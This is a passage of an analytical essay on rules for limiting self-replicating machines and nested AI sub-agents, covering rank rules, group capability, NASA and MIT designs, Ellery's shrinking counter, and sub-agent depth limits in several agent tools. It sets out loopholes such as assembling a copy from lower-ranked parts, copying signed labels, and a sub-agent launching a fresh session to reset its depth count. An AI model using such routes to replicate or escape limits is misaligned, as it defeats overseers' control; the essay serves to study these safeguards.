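### Why ranking individuals isn't enough

Let F(G) be the score of a group G of machines on some scale, where a group of one has the score of its only member. The descending rule guarantees that F({x}) < F({b}) for every machine x built by b, but it implies nothing about the score of those machines as a group.

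The scores of individual machines don't always show what the machines can do together. Suppose a safe has two locks, too far apart for one robot to turn both keys at once. Two identical robots would each score zero at opening it alone, but they could open it together. Robots that know no Chinese would also each score zero at reading a letter in Chinese, and even a thousand of them working together couldn't read it.

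To say anything about groups, the inspector needs a further assumption about how scores combine:

- If a group can never do better than its best member, it is enough to approve products one at a time. Accuracy breaks this assumption, since 101 products at 60% can reach 98%.
- If a group can never do better than the total of its members' scores, the inspector also has to limit that total. With a builder at 100 and products at 30, three products stay below the builder and four might not. Lifting fits this assumption, but the safe doesn't, because two zeros add up to zero.

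Of the four candidate scales, description length comes closest to having such a limit built in. Repetition adds very little to it, so a million identical robots take only about 20 bits more to describe than one, plus a small constant. The group ranks barely above a single robot and could easily still rank below its builder. But the limit applies only to the length of the description, and a million robots can still lift a million times as much as one.

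Capability scores have no such limit, so a regulator would have to impose one and decide which machines to count together. A group can include machines from different builders. If two factory machines each make three products that score 30, each set of three totals 90 and passes, but all six could still lift the same load together. A group can also include different kinds of machines. Srinivasan and colleagues also cite Erik Jones, Anca Dragan and Jacob Steinhardt, who showed that a person can combine two AI models, each safe when used alone, to carry out harmful tasks that neither can reliably complete.

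## Can a builder's products assemble a copy of it?

The workshop in the running example can build another workshop, but the descending rule forbids it. Suppose it builds a milling machine, an assembly robot and a cart instead. Each ranks below the workshop, so the rule allows all three. The three products then build a workshop together.

In general, a builder b makes products x₁ to xₙ, all lower than b. The products then build a machine y at b's level, or join together to become y. Everything b built satisfies the rule, but there are now two machines at b's level.

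In a line of machines where each has one builder, a strict order prevents a machine's products from assembling a copy of it, because each machine ranks below the one that built it. This reasoning doesn't apply to the copy y, which has several builders.

### Who built the last machine?

One answer is that y's builder is whichever product finished it. If that product carries the rule, as Morosoph's condition requires, the rule forbids the final step, because the product ranks below b and y doesn't.

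But the final step can be trivial, as it was for the robots that lacked only a battery. The *Theoretical Background* section of *Replicating systems concepts* (1982), a NASA study of a self-replicating lunar factory, describes a similar case in which a working robot picks a fuse off a conveyor belt and plugs it into an otherwise complete neighbouring robot.

A factory machine could use the same trick by building a copy of itself that is complete except for the fuse. The copy does nothing until a gripper inserts the fuse, so before then it scores zero on any test of delivered capability. Ranking by potential capability would catch this case, since a fuse costs very little. The potential of a quarter of a machine is less clear, because it depends on whether the inspector counts the other three quarters, standing next to it, as free.

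Counting the last machine as the builder would also rule out a lot of normal manufacturing. A modern jet aircraft has more than 200,000 unique parts, according to Freitas and Merkle. If levels are ranked by complexity, a riveting robot that puts in the last rivet would have built something far above its own level.

The inspector could instead hold the original builder responsible, since it made everything that matters. But a stranger's robot might find the pieces and assemble them years later. And if the products dock with one another, there is no separate machine to name as the builder.

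### Constructor, copier, controller and tape as separate products

Von Neumann noticed that one can divide a self-reproducing system this way. Freitas and Merkle quote his remark that it can have "parts whose functioning is necessary for the whole system to be self-reproductive" but which can't reproduce themselves. His own design is a good example. Suppose the original machine delivers its four components separately:

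| Product | What it can do alone | Why it can't reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Constructor | Build a machine from a tape | It has no tape |
| Copier | Duplicate a tape | It has no tape and can't build |
| Controller | Switch other devices on and off | It has no devices to switch |
| Tape | Nothing | It only stores the plans |

Suppose also that the controller in this version has wheels and an arm. The assembly could go as follows:

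1. The original builds a constructor and leaves it in a yard without a tape.
2. It builds a copier and a controller and leaves them in the same yard.
3. It makes a spare copy of its tape and puts that in the yard too.
4. The controller drives round, couples the constructor and the copier to itself, and inserts the tape.
5. The joined machine builds another constructor, copier and controller and duplicates the tape for them, as the original would have done.

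No product could reproduce before step 4. Afterwards, the joined machine is the original's equal.

Measured by description length, a tape that describes the other three components is nearly as complex as the whole machine, because a short program can work out the rest from it. A rule that required products to be simpler than their builder by a clear margin would therefore forbid the tape. But the original could make the tape in two halves, each about half as complex if neither repeats the other. An inspector might also decide that a tape isn't a machine and allow it.

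Some of the four components matter more than others because they can rebuild the rest. Once something switches it on, the constructor can use the tape to make a new copier and controller, but the copier, controller and tape can't make a new constructor. An inspector who confiscated only the copier would therefore not permanently stop the machine from reproducing.

The components may not even have to touch. Freitas and Merkle quote the complaint that much of the literature assumes a self-replicating machine must be a single assembly. If the four components stayed a few metres apart and exchanged tapes and signals, together they could do everything the original did, but an inspector looking for a copy of it would find none.

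### Two factories for the Moon

The NASA team developed two designs from von Neumann's remark. The first, unit replication, is a machine that copies itself whole. The second, unit growth, is a factory of specialised machines that cannot replicate alone but can together make every component of every machine in the factory.

Freitas and Merkle describe a unit replication design in which a universal constructor assembles complete duplicates from parts made on the site. In one plan, each unit makes three duplicates and then switches to making useful products. After three generations there are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 units. A descending rule, which lets a machine build only lower-level machines, would forbid the first duplicate.

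The growing factory starts from a "seed" of 100 tons. Five paving robots melt lunar soil into slabs for its floor, and mining robots dig up raw material. Separate sectors then extract chemicals, make parts and assemble machines. The design assumes the factory can replicate in a year. Freitas and Merkle give the example of thousandfold growth after ten years.

A paving robot, a mining robot, a furnace and a solar panel are each much simpler than the factory, can do much less, and can't build machines. On most scales, the factory is therefore allowed to build any number of each.

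The NASA study's engineering section, *Feasibility*, distinguishes replication from growth, in which a machine adds to its own mass. A factory that doubles in size hasn't produced a second machine. But the design has two identical halves, each with all three production sectors, so a doubled factory could presumably divide if it also had a second computer and enough robots. There would then be two factories, though no single act of building would have produced the second.

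*Feasibility* also treats repair, including the replacement of worn components, as a separate activity. Few regulators would want to forbid it. In the growing factory, however, the same robots use the same subassemblies for repairs and for new machinery, so an inspector can't tell from a part what it is for. A factory that keeps a spare for every component has all the parts for a second factory.

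### Sets that build sets

The earlier version of generation theory considers one machine at a time. Gitik (2018), in *A New Solution to the Optimal Seeding Problem*, lets sets of machines build sets of machines, because several robots may have to work together on a new one, and a family of robots may produce more than one. With M and R again as the sets of machines and resources, the generation function becomes

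G: 2ᴹ × 2ᴿ → 2ᴹ,

where 2ᴹ means all the subsets of M. The function takes a set of machines and a set of resources and gives the set of machines they produce. A set M₀ is self-replicating if, for some set of resources R₀,

G(M₀, R₀) = M₀.

A machine can still be a resource, but Gitik doesn't count a set as building a machine that was already among the resources it used, such as a finished robot taken off a shelf.

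The workshop's three products show why it matters to consider a builder's products together, not just individually. Metal and motors are plentiful. The mill can cut parts but can't fit them together. The assembly robot has the plans and can fit parts together, but it can't make them. The cart can only carry things.

| Machines working together | What they can build |
|---|---|
| Any one alone | Nothing |
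| Mill and cart | Nothing |
| Assembly robot and cart | Nothing |
| Mill and assembly robot | Any of the three |
| All three | Any of the three |

Given enough material for two machines, the mill and the assembly robot can make another mill and another assembly robot, so the pair is self-replicating. Yet an inspector who tested each machine individually would give the mill and the assembly robot a generation rank of 0, the same as the gripper. A descending rule based on that rank would let the workshop build all three. If a workshop is a mill and an assembly robot on one base, the pair could become a workshop by bolting themselves to a base.

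Gitik's own problem is how to start a robot colony in space cheaply. She defines a seed as a subset of the colony that can manufacture the whole colony. NASA's 100-ton seed also fits this definition. A self-replicating colony is always a seed of itself, but a smaller seed may be cheaper to launch. Here the mill and the assembly robot form a seed. If they weigh 800 kg together and the cart weighs 200 kg, sending only the seed cuts the cargo's mass by a fifth.

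To find the best seed, Gitik draws a graph with a point for every subset of the machines. An arrow runs from one subset to another if the first can produce the second. Every subset with a route to the full colony is a seed. A route's cost is the cost of transporting the starting subset plus the cost of each building step. Leaving out the cart makes sense only if building one at the destination costs less than sending it.

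A regulator could use the same graph to find which machines should never be together, since any group of products that can rebuild the original builder could be used to get around the rule. The regulator could also use it to choose which machine to withhold. Either the mill or the assembly robot would do, because each belongs to every such group. Withholding the cart would not help, because the mill and the robot can make one.

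But the graph doubles in size with every new type of machine. Twenty types have about a million subsets, and thirty have more than a billion. Gitik also assumes that somebody already knows what every subset of machines can produce from every subset of resources. That may be reasonable for a colony that engineers designed as a whole, but a regulator dealing with machines that nobody designed to work together would have to find this out.

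### What the MIT robots have built

Of real machines, the small robots from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that are meant to build copies of themselves and bigger robots come closest to a group that builds above its own level. *Self-replicating hierarchical modular robotic swarms* (Abdel-Rahman, Cameron and colleagues, 2022) describes robots and structures made from the same cubes, which are about 10 cm across and held together by magnets. A robot moves like an inchworm over a lattice of cubes and carries one cube at a time.

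The team built the small robot in hardware, but the 2022 paper shows it copying itself only in simulation. The larger robots, which would carry blocks two or four cubes wide, are proposed designs. The team also simulated groups of mixed sizes building a cone. For each level of detail in the cone, the best mix placed 9% to 80% more material per robot than a single small robot did.

Abdel-Rahman and colleagues estimate that each step up in size takes about 2.5 times as many robotic elements. A small robot that built the next size up on its own would clearly break a descending rule based on the number of parts, but if ten small robots each attached a few pieces, it would be hard to say that any one of them had broken the rule.

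Real robots have since done some of this. Smith, Abdel-Rahman and Gershenfeld explain in *Self-Reconfigurable Robots for Collaborative Discrete Lattice Assembly* (2024) that the earlier robots could not reproduce because their magnetic joints were too weak. They switched to solder joints, which take about six minutes each, and had one robot assemble a second from eight modules.

It is hard to say who built the second robot. A person fed in the modules one at a time, a central computer had planned the movements, and the first robot stacked the modules. The second robot also helped build itself. It heated its own joints to solder them. Towards the end, when the first robot could no longer reach the place for the next module, the unfinished robot moved until the first robot could reach it, and then moved out of the way.

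It is also uncertain whether the second robot is the first one's equal. *Feasibility* proposes a "Fertility Test", in which a newly built replica has to build a replica of its own. Smith and colleagues instead had the two robots work together on a small beam, passing cubes between them.

A computer rendering shows two robots that hold nine cubes between them and temporarily act as one larger robot. If real robots did this, the larger robot would exist only until the job was done, so someone inspecting them the next day would find two small robots.

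All these robots depend on modules that people make in advance from commercial motors, printed circuit boards and 3D-printed parts. Hod Lipson, a roboticist at Columbia University, told Science News Explores that because of this dependence, runaway replication wouldn't be an issue. That seems right for now, but the robots' level matters little here, since a more complex robot with the same dependence would be just as easy to stop.

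### Treating the group as the builder

The simplest fix is to treat everything that helped make a machine as a single builder. The machine then has to rank below the whole group.

However, a builder can get round this repair by adding a helper, which can make the rule allow reassembly. Suppose the constructor, copier, controller and tape have 10,000 parts between them, and a separate towing robot with 500 parts joins them together. The group has 10,500 parts and the finished machine has 10,000, so the machine counts as lower than its builder even though it is an exact copy of the original. If the four had joined themselves together, the group and the machine would have had the same number of parts, and the rule would have forbidden it.

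Such a rule would hardly affect ordinary factories. A car plant contains far more machinery than a car, so the plant as a whole is higher-level than anything it makes, and the riveting robot that finishes an aircraft is no longer a problem case.

This requires moderate monitoring, because someone has to record which machines worked on each product. The nanotechnology guidelines that Freitas and Merkle helped to draft already include a similar recommendation, that replicating systems generate audit trails. Human helpers are a problem, though, because if the person who fed modules to the MIT robot counts as a member of the group, the group outranks anything it could build.

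### Ranking every set below the original

A stricter repair compares the original builder with every set of machines descended from it. With F again as the score of a group, the rule is

F(S) < F({b}) for every set S of b's descendants.

The scale almost entirely determines what this rule forbids. If the scale is a count of parts, the rule would shut down ordinary factories. A factory machine with 40,000 parts could make thirteen mobile robots of 3,000 parts each, for a total of 39,000 parts. A fourteenth would bring the total to 42,000, so the machine would have to stop permanently after the thirteenth.

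Reproductive ability is a much better scale for this purpose. The test is whether any set of a machine's products could rebuild it. The workshop could make mills or assembly robots, but not both. *Theoretical Background* reports a common argument that machines can build only simpler machines, because an assembly line can make a car but no number of cars could construct an assembly line. The conclusion is wrong as a general law, but the observation about cars is true. Freitas and Merkle classify essentially all of today's factory machinery as "productive nonreplicators", which make other things but can't copy themselves.

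Toolmakers would be the exception. A highly automated firm that sold mills, furnaces, motors and assembly robots might offer enough to equip another plant like its own. To keep its products from assembling a copy of it, the firm would have to stop selling something the copy needs or leave some of the work to people.

The inspector may not have to test each of the billion subsets. An extra machine can stand idle, so adding one shouldn't reduce what a set can build. If the complete set of products can't rebuild the original, no smaller set can either, so one test of the complete set is enough. (This shortcut wouldn't work for a scale such as accuracy, where extra members can make a group worse.) But the test is hard. The inspector has to show that thousands of machines can't rebuild the original in any arrangement, and has to do so again whenever a new type of machine appears.

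The rule also doesn't cover combinations of machines from different builders. If one company makes only mills and another makes only assembly robots, both obey the rule, but a customer can buy one of each and use them together. To prevent that, the inspector would have to consider every machine on the market, and once assembly robots were common, nobody could sell a mill without breaking the rule.

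### Withholding one part

The last repair lets the products do almost everything, but only people can supply one necessary part, like the "vitamin" that Freitas and Merkle favour. That part might be a controller that every assembly robot needs.

This forbids very little. Ordinary factories already buy parts they can't make, and the workshop could sell mills and assembly robots to the same customer. It also needs the least monitoring, because an inspector only has to count controllers. There can never be more working assembly robots than controllers, and moving a controller from an old robot to a new one doesn't change the total.

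The lunar factory's designers wanted it to make all its own materials and parts, including computer chips. The chip-making plant accounted for about 7 of the seed's 100 tons. Under such a restriction, the factory might have to do without this plant. It could still produce most of its own mass, but it would need chips from Earth for every new factory.

The withheld part has to be one that the other machines can't replace, which rules out the cart and von Neumann's copier. The broadcast design that Freitas and Merkle favour withholds the tape, since the machines hold no description of themselves. But a machine that recorded the broadcast would have its own tape, unless encryption prevented this, and a tape is the easiest of the four components to copy. A physical part is safer if it is hard to obtain. The MIT robots couldn't work without their control modules, but those use a microcontroller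 that anyone can buy.

Another of the nanotechnology guidelines recommends routing control signals throughout a device so that its subassemblies don't function independently. This is a sensible precaution against a piece breaking off and running by itself. If it were the only precaution, though, it would widen the loophole, because a descending rule gives the lowest possible score to a subassembly that does nothing on its own. A builder could produce an entire copy of itself in such pieces, and every piece would pass.

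Withholding a part prevents replication only while the part is missing. If the lunar factory went ten years without a chip plant and then received one, that single 7-ton delivery would enable the whole site to replicate. An inspector who ranked the chip plant alone would have no reason to stop the delivery, because the plant couldn't build a factory by itself.

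## Could levels be assigned to machines instead of measured?

Every scale so far depends on something difficult to find out about a machine, such as what it can do or build. A generation counter avoids this. Somebody gives the first machine a number, each product gets a number one lower than its builder's, and a machine at zero may not build. If the factory machine has 2, the mobile robot it builds has 1, and the gripper the robot builds has 0. The first number limits how many generations can follow, and an inspector only has to read a label to find a machine's level.

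The label has to be hard to copy as well as hard to change. Suppose the regulator adds a cryptographic signature to each label, so that changing a 1 to a 5 makes the signature invalid. A mobile robot at level 1 could still build another mobile robot and give it an exact copy of its own signed label. The new robot would then be at level 1 instead of level 0, and it could copy the label onto its own products in the same way, without end. A register of which machine has which label would expose the duplicates, but somebody would have to maintain and check it.

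### A tail that gets shorter

In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines*, Ellery (2022) borrows a counter from living cells. Human chromosomes have protective caps called telomeres, which lose 50 to 200 letters of DNA each time a cell divides. After about 50 divisions, the telomeres are too short and the cell stops dividing. Biologists call this the Hayflick limit.

Ellery's self-replicating machine would store its instructions in magnetic core memory, an old type of computer memory in which each small magnetic ring holds one bit. It tolerates radiation well, and the Moon has the materials to make it. A tail of blank memory cells leads into the instructions, with one cell for each round of replication the machine may carry out. A round has four stages:

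1. The parent removes one cell from its own tail.
2. A second counter sets the number of offspring for this round, nominally two.
3. The parent assembles blank hardware for the offspring, with a tail as short as its own now is.
4. The parent copies its instructions into the offspring's memory.

The first stage makes this stricter than an ordinary generation counter. If only the product's number fell, the parent could go on building for ever and the population would never stop growing, even though every line ended. In Ellery's design the parent runs out too. One machine with a three-cell tail becomes three machines with two cells each, then nine with one, then 27 with none. If each machine makes r offspring per round and the tail has i cells, the final population is

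P = (1 + r)ⁱ.

With two offspring per round and 13 cells, this gives 1,594,323 machines, close to Ellery's example limit of 1.5 million. For probes to explore the Galaxy, Ellery suggests 24 rounds and a population of 424 billion, though the formula gives about 282 billion. Each extra cell triples the population, so a first machine with 16 cells instead of 13 could lead to 43 million machines.

Ellery has the machine physically remove a cell because this is more robust than reducing a number in software. The second counter is the weak point, because if it fails, a parent could keep making offspring in the same round without losing another cell. Ellery compares this to cancer, in which cells usually reactivate an enzyme that rebuilds their telomeres and then divide without limit. The tail would still restrict the number of generations that followed, but not the number of machines in each. Machines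 that made only one offspring per round wouldn't need the second counter, but they would take 20 or 21 rounds to reach a population of 1.5 million.

The last layer of protection is a computer virus stored in the machine's memory, which activates if the parent starts on a third offspring in one round. Ellery first considers a virus that would set every connection in the machine's neural networks to zero, so that any new circuits would have broken links. But thin whiskers of metal sometimes grow between electronic components and might reconnect them. Ellery therefore prefers a virus that makes the networks output their own connection strengths, leaving them useless for anything else. The trigger presumably needs its own way of counting, because a second counter stuck at one would never reach three.

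These precautions work better against accidents than against deliberate evasion. The parent assembles its offspring's tail, and a machine that can make all the memory cells for its instructions can easily make a few more. Only its program stops it from doing so. People could supply ready-made tails instead, but the machine would then depend on deliveries.

### Master copies

The LessWrong post *Keeping self-replicating nanobots in check* builds the level into the instructions themselves. Its purpose is to stop mutations from spreading among microscopic robots that replicate:

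- An ordinary robot never copies its own instructions. It downloads them from a master robot.
- The master robot has a master copy in a different format, such as a program that writes out ordinary copies.
- A new master robot gets its master copy from a larger, second-order master, and so on upwards.

No copy can produce another at its own level, so a mutated ordinary copy does not spread beyond the robot that has it. The post's author thought this was safer than having robots check their own instructions, because a large mutation might disable the check but leave replication working.

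Thomas Kwa replied that checking would probably be enough. Error-correcting computer memory already has an error rate about a billion times lower than human DNA, and better codes could bring the expected number of errors below one among all the robots anyone will ever build. A mutation couldn't easily turn the correction off, because the memory corrects the data as part of reading it. The author agreed and added a note to the top of the post saying that the idea probably isn't necessary. They also sketched a code in which a single error would turn all the later instructions into nonsense, much like the encrypted blueprints that Freitas and Merkle recommend.

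Another commenter objected that the hierarchy only moves the problem up a level, because people would have to worry about runaway or mutated masters. The author replied that the highest machines would be bigger and fewer, and so perhaps easier to control or destroy, but that a mutation at the top would still be a big problem.

Kwa's objection is convincing about mutation, but error correction doesn't limit the number of copies. A hierarchy could limit it if people controlled the highest machines and each master could issue only a certain number of copies. This would be hard to arrange for software. According to the post, the hierarchy should fail only if a large mutation creates an entirely new way of copying the instructions, but every ordinary computer already has a command that copies files.

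### Instructions and parts from outside

If people keep the top level for themselves, two levels may be enough. In the broadcast architecture, Freitas and Merkle separate the machine that builds from the computer that directs it. One central computer sends instructions a step at a time to many constructors, which carry them out as they arrive. The constructors contain no plans and very little equipment for interpreting any. Living cells work similarly, with the nucleus sending chemical messages to as many as ten million ribosomes, which make proteins.

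Freitas and Merkle call this architecture "inherently safe" because a constructor can't function without the signal. Sitaker points out that one person could stop all replication by pressing an emergency button at the transmitter.

A constructor could still escape this control by recording the broadcast, and Sitaker notes that even a very cheap computer now has a gigabyte of memory. The safest constructors would be too small to store the full program. Sitaker thinks this may be possible if self-replication lets engineers make much smaller robots.

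In the vitamin architecture, machines depend on an outside supply of a part rather than a signal. That supply limits the number of machines, so they need no counter. One molecular assembler that Freitas and Merkle discuss might need only acetylene and a single type of vitamin molecule.

A person's work can serve the same purpose. Sitaker suggests somebody could carry buckets of finished parts from one robot to another, or install the last fuse. Loading the raw materials by hand would also work, but digging is the stage most likely to damage buildings or injure people, so Sitaker would rather automate it.

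Freitas and Merkle think the two architectures together would almost rule out replication outside a highly artificial setting. Neither is much use far from Earth, though, because a radio signal takes more than four years to reach even the nearest star, and a spare part would take far longer. Ellery likewise rules out cutting off supplies as a safeguard for interstellar probes, so a counter that travels with the machine is attractive there.

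The nanotechnology guidelines that Freitas and Merkle helped draft also suggest programming termination dates into devices. Every product can have the same date as its builder, so no counter has to decrease from one generation to the next. But the date would have to be soon if the machines copied themselves daily.

### How deep can sub-agents go?

Software companies already assign levels to AI agents. An agent can start sub-agents to handle parts of a task, and these may start sub-agents of their own. The program that runs them keeps track of how many layers down each one is, and some programs set a maximum depth. The defaults in the companies' own documentation in 2026 were:

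| Tool | Date of documentation | Default depth limit | Sub-agents running at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | November | 3 | 20 per session |
| Codex | May | 1 | 6 |
| Codex | September | None listed | Codex chooses unless the user sets a limit |
| OpenClaw | October | 5 | 5 per agent |

In Claude Code, a sub-agent in the third layer normally doesn't receive the tool for starting other sub-agents, so it has to do the work itself. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* explains that users can change the depth limit, and that setting it to one turns nesting off.

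OpenAI's *Subagents* recommended keeping Codex's depth limit at one layer unless the user specifically needed more, because a higher limit could turn broad instructions into "repeated fan-out", with higher costs and delays. In September, OpenAI's online Chinese documentation no longer listed a depth setting. Codex might still have a limit that users can't change, so the missing setting doesn't prove that the depth is now unlimited.

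OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, allows five layers by default, which is also the most a user can choose. OpenClaw's *Nested sub-agents and authentication* describes how the host program records which session started each sub-agent. The host keeps these records, and an agent can't supply its own version when it starts another agent. This is a good way to protect a label, because an agent's level isn't stored in its notes and so can't be raised by editing them.

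The levels don't restrict capability. A nested sub-agent in Claude Code runs on its parent's model by default, but the user can choose a different one. An agent running on Haiku could therefore start a sub-agent on the much larger Opus. The sub-agent would be one level lower but considerably more capable than its builder.

### Counting everything together

Suppose the depth limit is three and every machine above the bottom layer makes ten others. The first machine makes ten, those ten make 100, and those 100 make 1,000. All 1,110 new machines are within the limit. With a population budget of 50 for the whole family, the first machine could make its ten and those ten could make 40 more, but after that no machine in the family could build one.

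A limit on each builder doesn't have the same effect. By default, OpenClaw lets each agent, including nested ones, have five active sub-agents. If every agent used its full allowance, one main agent could have 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125 = 3,905 sub-agents at the same time. Claude Code's limit of 20 running sub-agents covers the whole session, so it is closer to a population budget. But Claude can resume a finished sub-agent even when 20 are already running, and one high-effort mode ignores the limit. The total number of sub-agents over a session is also unlimited.

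The Linux operating system has a stricter version for processes, which are running programs. A program that keeps starting copies of itself can use up all the available process numbers before it runs out of memory. The Linux kernel documentation's *Process Number Controller* describes how an administrator can put processes into a group and set a maximum number of processes for it. Once the group is full, any attempt to start another process in it fails.

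Groups can contain smaller groups, and the process count for an outer group includes everything inside it. In the documentation's example, the outer group has a limit of two. A process moves into an inner group with no limit of its own and tries to start more processes, but the attempts fail because the strictest limit above it applies. New groups have no limit by default, so somebody has to set one.

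Linux counts only the processes that exist now. If each process starts one successor and then stops, the chain can continue forever with no more than two processes at a time. A depth limit would end that chain, so a regulator who relied on this kind of count would need one as well. A depth limit alone would still allow a thousand machines at once.

A single budget can limit the total number of products and end every line of descent if builders divide it instead of copying it. Suppose the first machine has 50 permits. Making a product uses up one permit, and the builder may give the product some of those that remain. If it gives nine to its first product, it has 40 left for itself. The machines can never make more than 50 products in total, however they share the permits. Every line ends because a product always has fewer permits than its builder had before making it.

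Ellery's tail works differently because the parent copies it. One machine with 13 cells becomes three machines with 12 cells each, or 36 cells in all. Permits work only if a machine can't duplicate them. A physical part that is hard to make, such as a vitamin part, meets this condition almost automatically. A digital permit is only data, so someone would have to keep a central record of which permits had already been used.

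### Does the product have to carry the rule?

Morosoph's rule and Ellery's counter both depend on each new machine carrying the restriction. Each parent has to build the tail into its offspring and copy the program that enforces the restriction, and a single failure could leave every later generation unrestricted.

In Linux and the agent tools, the surrounding system enforces the limit, so the product doesn't need to inherit anything, but the limit applies only within that system. A sub-agent in Claude Code can normally run commands on the user's computer, including one that starts a new Claude Code session. Unless the user's permissions blocked that command, the new session would presumably count its layers from zero. Its processes would still count toward a Linux limit on the group, but processes on another computer would not.

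The "succession" problem in *Demonstrating Restraint* is that each AI system would have to pass its guarantee on to the next. Checking this once wouldn't be enough, because anybody with a model's weights can cheaply undo much of the training that makes it refuse requests. An inspector would also have to establish that nobody had altered the model since. Proving that no undisclosed system lacks the guarantee might require tracking large amounts of computing power across a whole country.

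A guarantee that persists through every generation would probably also suppress people's ability to change an AI system's goals, which many researchers think is necessary to prevent accidents.

A generation counter reduces these problems but doesn't remove them. "Give every product a lower number and this same rule" is far more precise than the guarantee in *Demonstrating Restraint* that AI systems won't help the United States threaten other countries' survival. That guarantee might also have to cover technologies the systems help invent. A counter has a similar gap, since an AI system at level zero could design a powerful machine and leave a person to build it. The person has no number to pass on, so somebody would have to decide whether the new machine starts at zero or gets a new allowance of generations.

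### What the number leaves out

If the enforcement works, an assigned level avoids much of the trouble with measured ones. It doesn't rise when a product learns something or gets better software, and a builder can't lower it by making its product do badly on a test. It can even cope with products that join together, because the joined machine can take the lowest number among its parts. Four parts at level zero would then form a machine that isn't allowed to build, even if together they were a perfect copy of their original builder. (A part without a number would need one first.)

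But the number doesn't measure how dangerous a machine is, even if the counter works perfectly. A product may be identical to its builder except for its label, and IDAIS's red line would forbid making such a copy without human approval. A product may also be much more powerful than its builder. A factory machine at level 2 could make an AI system at level 1 that is far better than people at breaking into computers, and the last product, at level 0, could do enormous damage without building anything.

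Someone also has to choose the first number. A regulator could derive it from the largest acceptable population, as Ellery does with 1.5 million, but no formula gives the right population for a machine whose abilities nobody has measured. When a company's machines reach level 0, the company can ask for new ones at level 3. The regulator then has to decide, without help from the label, whether three more generations of that machine would be safe.
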